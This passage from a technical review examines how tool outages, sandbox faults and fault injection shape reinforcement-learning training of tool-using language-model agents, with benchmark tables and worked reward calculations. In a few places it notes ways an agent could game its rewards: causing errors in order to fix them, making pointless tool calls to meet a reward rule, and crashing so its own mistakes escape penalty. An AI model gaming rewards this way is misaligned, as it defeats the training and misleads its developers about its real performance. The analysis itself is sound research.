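Without the list, failure examples raised the recovery rate of three models by about 29 to 40 percentage points compared with training on successes alone, but left Llama's unchanged. The effect on task success was weaker, with gains for Qwen and AM-Thinking, no change for Gemma, and a drop from 47.3 to 42.7 percent for Llama. Much of PALADIN's overall gain therefore comes from looking up the right response in the list during use.

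Three of the four models also took more steps per task than their untrained versions. Gemma's average rose from about 2.1 to 3.2, as we would expect if it had learned to retry.

These results may overstate how well the models would recover with real tools. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the agents, using guidelines about which recoveries to expect. An agent could score well by recovering in a way GPT-5 rates highly, even if a real tool would respond differently.

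Models trained by imitation don't always keep trying after a tool call fails. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) scores how actively agents explore after a tool call goes wrong. When the environment redirected agents to a different tool or value, those trained by reinforcement learning scored above 0.86, while the scores of those trained by imitation fell to nearly zero.

### Practising recovery through reinforcement learning

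In reinforcement learning, a model can practise recovering from errors and earn reward when it succeeds. The clearest evidence about giving up comes from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which compares a model trained with clean tools with one trained in randomly varying environments. In one part of the test, a tool returns a temporary error and the model has to call it again.

| | Trained with clean tools | Trained with varied environments |
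|---|---|---|
| Failed test cases | 808 | 702 |
| Model made no further call | 380 | About 240 |
| Model made a wrong call | 428 | About 462 |

The model trained with clean tools often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and suggested trying again later. It can't have learned this from failures during reinforcement learning, because its tools worked. Training in varied environments made the model give up less often, whereas learned avoidance would have made it give up more often. The improvement was only partial, though, because the model also made slightly more wrong calls.

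Recovery training doesn't have to make a model worse when its tools work. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks with injected failures. On new tasks with failures, the model's success rate rose from 20.1 to 26.4 percent when there was no alternative tool, and from 31.9 to 38.8 percent when there was one. With working tools, the full system scored 63.9 percent and the original model 64.3 percent, a difference well within the variation between test runs.

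This result can be consistent with the TravelPlanner result because the two experiments make different comparisons. *Bench2Robust* compares its trained system with the model before training, while the TravelPlanner study compares models that all received reinforcement learning. A four-billion-parameter model trained for the same time with working tools might have improved beyond 64.3 percent, which would mean that tool failures made the training less effective.

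In another approach, the model works out what went wrong after an error and what to change before it makes the next call. This is easier if the error message is specific. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) extends GRPO with training on recovery from failed calls, and compares a generic error prompt with feedback that a simulator writes for the particular error. The table shows average scores on four kinds of tool-use task.

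| Model | GRPO | With generic errors | With specific errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 37.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 44.0 | 46.8 |

Generic error messages improved the average by about 1 point and specific ones by 3 to 4.5, so most of the gain from specific messages didn't come from extra practice alone. Sun and Kazakov saw no clear benefit from better messages in their knowledge-graph experiments, but their model often had to correct an entity and a relation together. Specific messages probably also help less with an outage, since the model's request was already correct.

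### Why the same failures can help or harm

Failures in real use may be more frequent than the TravelPlanner model could tolerate. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool outputs, of which 24,510 (13.8 percent) were errors. Some of these may have been the agents' own mistakes, so the rate of outages was probably lower. *Agent-Reflex* sorts the errors into eight families and injects each family equally often during training, so that the model gets enough practice with the rare ones.

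Injecting more failures gives a model more practice at recovery but fewer successes to learn from. A rough calculation based on the TravelPlanner set-up shows how quickly the extra practice stops being worthwhile. Five passes over 1,000 requests, with eight trajectories per request in each pass, produce 40,000 trajectories. Suppose each trajectory needs nine successful calls, the model retries only 5 percent of failed calls at first, and any failure it doesn't fix ruins the plan. Suppose also that 12.2 percent of the remaining plans succeed.

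| Failure rate per call | Successful trajectories | Those that include a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,880 | 0 |
| 1% | 4,480 | 20 |
| 5% | 3,150 | 70 |
| 10% | 1,980 | 87 |

Raising the failure rate from 5 to 10 percent adds only 17 successful recoveries and removes more than 1,100 successful trajectories. A 1 percent rate removes hardly any successes, but the model sees few successful retries. In the puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model needed about 35 groups with a winning example to have a 50 percent chance of learning a rare action. That number may not apply to travel planning, but it suggests that a very low failure rate could be harmless without the model learning anything about recovery.

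Training on injected failures helps only if the model can recover from them. Suppose a tool returns an error in all eight trajectories for a request. Three retry, and one of those succeeds. The other five give up and fail. The successful trajectory gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the three retries average about +0.63 and training favours retrying. If the outage is permanent, no retry can succeed. The group then provides no training signal unless some of the trajectories that give up guess correctly, in which case training discourages retrying.

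Training also has to reward good recoveries, and an outcome reward doesn't do this if the model makes an unrelated mistake later. Rewarding the recovery itself would avoid this problem, but the model might then learn to cause errors just to fix them.

Tool failures do less damage once the model knows how to recover from them, so it matters when training introduces them. In the calculation above, a model that retried each failed call once would keep about 4,460 of its 4,880 successful trajectories at a 10 percent failure rate, instead of 1,980. This is a reason to teach recovery first, through examples like PALADIN's, or to start with few failures and add more later, much as ZeroSearch does with noisy documents.

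*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a gradual approach on a much larger scale. Developers at the Chinese company Meituan analysed the main sources of noise in real environments, then injected several types and levels of noise into training, making it more complex over time. They credit this with substantially improving the model's robustness. The model has 560 billion parameters and trained in more than 10,000 environments, so it may tolerate failure rates that a three-billion-parameter model could not. Its general benchmark scores can't show how much the noise contributed, because much else about the training also changed.

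Researchers could separate the effect of timing from that of the failure rate by training two copies of one model with the same total number of failures, spread evenly for one copy and concentrated late in training for the other. They could then test both copies with working and failing tools, and count their calls, to see whether early failures lead to avoidance, weaker planning or better recovery.

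## Keeping environment faults out of the learning signal

An environment fault is a failure caused by the tool or its infrastructure, such as an outage or a sandbox crash, rather than by the model's own code or query. An outcome reward does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure. Developers can keep the fault from reaching the model, leave the affected trajectory out of the update, or change the reward so that the fault does less harm.

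### Preventing faults and hiding them from the model

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab trained a research agent with five tools: web search, page reading, academic search, a file parser and a Python interpreter. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explains that when outside services are slow, fail or give inconsistent results, developers can't tell whether a bad outcome reflects the model or its environment. Every tool call therefore passes through a management layer that

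- limits the number of requests per second;
- stores results so that it can reuse them;
- retries calls that time out;
- switches to a backup, such as a second search service, if the main one fails;
- keeps working with reduced service when a failure isn't critical.

If a service and its backup each fail independently on 5 percent of calls, both fail on only 0.25 percent. The model gets ordinary results for the rest, although a backup search engine may return weaker ones. Restoring missing documents to a search corpus similarly prevents faults.

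An unreliable sandbox can seriously disrupt training. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), early training of the previous version of KAT-Coder, the KwaiKAT team's coding agent, often crashed or improved only slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. They then checked a sample of trajectories and found that about 16 percent contained at least one sandbox failure.

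| Fault | Effect | Share affected before the fix | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks nearly full of software images | The sandbox slowed down and timed out | 6–7% | Under 1% |
| Wrong system settings | The test program gave wrong verdicts, which flipped the reward | 6–7% | Under 1% |
| All sandbox faults | | About 16% | Under 2% |

In the worst cases, a single misalignment in the sandbox left the outputs of about 40 later steps empty. The model had to keep working without seeing the results of its commands, and the final reward did not account for the fault.

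Flipped rewards are especially harmful on hard tasks. Suppose 5 percent of trajectories solve a task, and 6.5 percent of rewards flip for correct and wrong solutions alike. Training would then reinforce more failures (6.2 percent of all trajectories) than successes (4.7 percent). If 80 percent of trajectories solved the task, fewer than 2 percent of the rewarded ones would be wrong.

After the fixes, training collapsed about a tenth as often. Other parts of the training also changed, so the sandbox fixes may not account for the whole improvement. The evidence covers collapses and slow learning rather than the number of tool calls, so it doesn't show that the faults taught the model to avoid its tools.

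### Retrying a command or resuming from a saved state

A training system can safely repeat a search because searching changes nothing, but repeating a shell command is riskier. Suppose a coding agent adds a line to a settings file and the connection drops before the result arrives. The system can't tell whether the command ran. If it did, an automatic retry adds the line a second time, and a test may later fail because of a duplicate that isn't visible to the model.

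Chang and colleagues retry a command in Rufus-Air only when the failure proves that the command never started running. Otherwise, the model receives an error and can decide what to do. If the command was meant to add a line to a file, for example, the model can read the file to see whether the line is there.

This rule doesn't help when the whole sandbox crashes. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles such crashes by returning to a saved point. Each saved point contains the sandbox's files, its running processes and the model's context at the same moment, just after a command finishes. Restoring only the files could leave the context describing a server that is no longer running. After a restore, the model generates its next steps afresh, because replaying the old commands could give different results if, for instance, they depend on the time of day.

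Saving requires pausing the sandbox, so Belayer tries to do it while the model is writing its next response. It saves when

$$p \times C \geq O$$

where *p* is the chance that the next step fails, *C* is the time needed to redo the work since the last saved point, and *O* is the delay that saving is expected to add. With a 1 percent chance of failure and 300 seconds of unsaved work, saving is worthwhile if it adds no more than 3 seconds.

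When Zhou and colleagues injected failures at 1 percent of steps, restarting interrupted trajectories from the beginning increased the time needed to generate a batch by 48.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent with Belayer. They also ran three fixed sequences of commands many times and interrupted 593 of these runs at random moments. After recovery, every interrupted run ended with the same files and process state as an uninterrupted one.

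Belayer works only if the system detects the failure. The system wouldn't detect KAT-Coder's empty outputs, and the next saved point would include them. Belayer also can't undo changes to services outside the sandbox.

An undetected fault can mislead the model as well as interrupt it. In one example, Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error that appeared as ordinary tool output. The model treated it as a problem in the task, changed its approach, and did not find the real bug. Injecting faults with a probability of 0.5 percent during training affected about 9 percent of trajectories and visibly changed the validation curves. The travel planner tolerated failure rates of up to 5 percent, perhaps because its error messages correctly stated that the tool was unavailable.

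### Removing damaged trajectories

Some faults will get through, but the training system can leave the affected trajectories out of the update. In Rufus-Air's coding stage, Chang and colleagues mark a trajectory as aborted if, for example, the sandbox fails to start, the test program times out or the connection drops. They remove it from its group before calculating the advantages.

The order of these two steps matters. In the earlier group of eight trajectories, one of the four with a tool call was correct, and so were two of the four direct answers. Suppose a sandbox crash caused all three failures among the tool-call trajectories. The table shows the total advantage for each kind of trajectory.

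| Treatment of the three crashes | With a call | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong answers | −1.03 | +1.03 |
| Calculate advantages, then leave them out | +1.29 | +1.03 |
| Leave them out, then calculate advantages | +0.82 | −0.82 |

Counting the crashes as wrong answers penalizes tool calls for the sandbox's failures. In the second row, the crashes no longer discourage calls directly, but their zero rewards still lower the group's average, so the direct answers receive a positive total even though half of them were wrong. Chang and colleagues' order, in the last row, avoids this problem. But the update is noisy because the evidence in favor of calling now comes from a single surviving trajectory.

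The coding stage raised Rufus-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 65.6 to 67.8 percent. That gain came from the whole stage, so it doesn't show how much the removal contributed.

### Why removal affects heavy tool users most

Each tool call adds to the risk of a fault, so removing trajectories with faults discards more of those that use tools heavily. Suppose half of a model's trajectories make 5 calls and are correct 40 percent of the time, while the other half make 55 calls and are correct 60 percent of the time. If each call has an independent 2 percent chance of a fault, 90 percent of the short trajectories finish without one, but only 33 percent of the long ones do. The long trajectories then make up only 27 percent of those that remain, so the batch contains much less evidence about the better strategy.

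If faults occur at random, removing damaged trajectories weakens the signal in favour of long searches but doesn't reverse it, because 60 percent of the surviving long trajectories are still correct. Counting damaged trajectories as wrong would reverse the signal, because long trajectories would then score about 20 percent and short ones about 36 percent.

Replacing each damaged trajectory with a new attempt doesn't correct the imbalance. A new long attempt must again get through 55 calls without a fault, and the model may choose the short strategy instead. Resuming from a saved point largely avoids the problem because the completed calls aren't lost. Another option is to give surviving long trajectories more weight, but in the example each would count about three times as much, which would make the updates noisier.

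Removing trajectories with environment faults can discard much of the evidence from the hardest tasks, because large programs use more memory and long test suites are more likely to time out. It can also spare the model a penalty for its own mistakes, for example when a badly written program uses up all the memory and the system classifies the crash as an environment fault. Crashing is then penalized less than a wrong answer, so training may make such crashes more likely.

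### Trajectories that reach a limit

A trajectory can also end because it runs out of tokens or turns. Tongyi Lab excludes some unsuccessful trajectories from the loss, including those that exceed the length limit without giving an answer. In its preliminary experiments, training on all unsuccessful trajectories made learning much less stable and could eventually cause the policy to collapse. The lab gives no figures for this comparison.

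Chang and colleagues also mask trajectories that reach the token limit in their reasoning and coding stages, which come before the stages with tools. They monitor the share of trajectories that reach the limit, because masked trajectories don't contribute to learning. Partway through the coding stage, they raised the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. For the search agent, they give trajectories that reach the limit a small penalty instead of masking them.

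Removing trajectories that run out of room before answering has a different effect from removing sandbox crashes. A crash can interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded, but a trajectory that runs out of room has already failed. Suppose that out of ten long searches, three give the right answer, one gives a wrong answer and six run out of room. The success rate is 30 percent, but removing those six makes it appear to be 75 percent. If direct answers are correct half the time, training will favour long searches even though direct answers succeed more often.

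Masking can keep a model from learning to avoid its tools, but it can also encourage searches that rarely finish. Chang and colleagues discourage such searches with a small penalty for running out of budget, though this also penalises a model whose context filled up because a tool returned too much text.

### Rewarding useful searches

Rewarding good search results could keep training from discouraging a useful call when the model then answers incorrectly. Jin and colleagues tested a bonus of 0.1 for correctly formatted trajectories that retrieve the right answer but give a wrong final one. The table gives average exact match (EM) over seven datasets.

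| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons and barely changed in the fourth. Increasing the bonus made the PPO-trained 7B model worse. Jin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward is already enough for the model to learn to write good queries.

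These models trained with a working search engine, so the experiment doesn't test whether the bonus would prevent avoidance. The bonus probably wouldn't help much with a broken engine, because the model gets no bonus when a search returns irrelevant passages, however good its query was.

Rufus-Air removes the advantage of avoiding tools in another way, by requiring two successful calls for a positive reward. If the search service is down for a whole group, direct answers can't score higher than attempted searches. But if an outage affects only some trajectories, those lose their reward by chance. The rule also requires only that the calls run, so a model can make two pointless calls and then answer from memory. Chang and colleagues examine trajectories for this behaviour.

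They also removed every question that the model answered correctly without tools in at least one of eight attempts, about a quarter of the set. This lowers *p*₀, the model's accuracy without tool calls, in the break-even formula, so even a fairly unreliable search engine remains worth using.

### Penalising empty results and repeated calls

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, train a separate model to rewrite a search agent's queries. Its reward depends on whether the search results mention the entities that the agent needs at that step. For each entity, the score is

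- +1 if only the rewritten queries find it;
- +0.1 if both the original and the rewritten queries find it;
- −0.8 if only the original queries find it;
- −0.2 if neither finds it.

The reward is normally the average of these scores. It becomes −1 if the rewritten queries are missing or unreadable, or if the average is negative and at least half of the rewritten queries return no results. This penalty is meant to stop the model from producing useless queries, but a search outage can also trigger it. If the search engine is down and returns nothing for either set of queries, each entity scores −0.2, and the penalty then lowers the reward from −0.2 to −1.

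This penalty can't teach the rewriting model to avoid searching, since the agent decides when to search. If developers applied it directly to the agent, answering without a search would become the safer choice whenever the search engine was unreliable.

Reinforcement learning with the full reward improved the rewriting model. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, the WebSailor agent's accuracy rose from 15.6 percent with a rewriting model trained only to imitate examples to 17.6 percent after reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty for empty results.

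Developers can reduce the risk by penalising only errors that clearly come from the model. KAT-Coder's reward penalises calls that fail because of missing or incorrect parameters. Chang and colleagues reduce the search agent's reward by up to half, depending on what share of its calls are malformed. Neither rule penalises a well-formed query that returns nothing.

Penalties on the number of calls carry a related risk. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen and colleagues warn that uniform penalties or hard limits can suppress useful calls on difficult questions. Their method, EAPO, multiplies the reward by

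$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c-c_{\min})}$$

where *d* is the share of the group's trajectories that are wrong, *c* is the number of calls, *c*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number in any correct trajectory, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the exponential term is 0.5 for a particular trajectory. If 14 of 16 trajectories are correct, its reward falls by 44 percent. If only 2 are correct, it falls by 6 percent.

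EAPO targets excessive tool use, so its results don't show how it would handle a faulty tool. An outage that causes more wrong answers would raise *d* and weaken the penalty. But if one trajectory gets its result immediately and another retries three times after a temporary fault, the formula penalizes the extra calls as redundant. TACA changes the training weights on tool calls rather than the reward, so it doesn't penalize each retry in this way.

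Errors in grading can also distort the signal. In Rufus-Air's search stage, a language model grades the answers and may give partial credit inconsistently. Standard GRPO divides each trajectory's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. In a group of 16, one trajectory that scores 0.1 above the rest therefore gets the same advantage, +3.75, as one that scores 1 above them. Chang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in this division. The model trained without it scored higher at every matched evaluation, ranging from 55.8 to 64.8 compared with 49.7 to 58.7. Removing the division keeps small grading errors from having large effects, but it doesn't correct the reward when the grader marks a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

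### Practice with the faults that remain in use

A model trained in a cleaner environment gets less practice with the failures it will meet later. An agent trained behind Tongyi's management layer may rarely see an outage. That is reasonable if the developers also deploy it behind the same layer, but the agent loses that protection if a user connects it directly to a search service. In *AgentRobustBench*, the model trained with clean tools often gave up after a temporary error that another call would have fixed.

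The KwaiKAT team removes accidental sandbox faults but deliberately adds others to its training data, including missing software, temporary command failures, truncated outputs and noisy logs. The team wants the model to keep investigating instead of stopping at the first failure. As with the experiments on injected failures, this helps only if the model recovers often enough to learn from its successes.

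If a command fails once and works on the next attempt, a model that retries can still solve the task and earn the reward, provided the test program works. But if the test program gives the wrong verdict, nothing the model does can correct the reward. Under Rufus-Air's retry rule, the model still gets some useful practice in dealing with commands that may or may not have run.

Developers who inject failures also have to exempt them from the other protections. If the management layer retries an injected failure automatically, it never reaches the model. If the training system removes every trajectory that contains one, the model encounters the failures but learns nothing from recovering from them.
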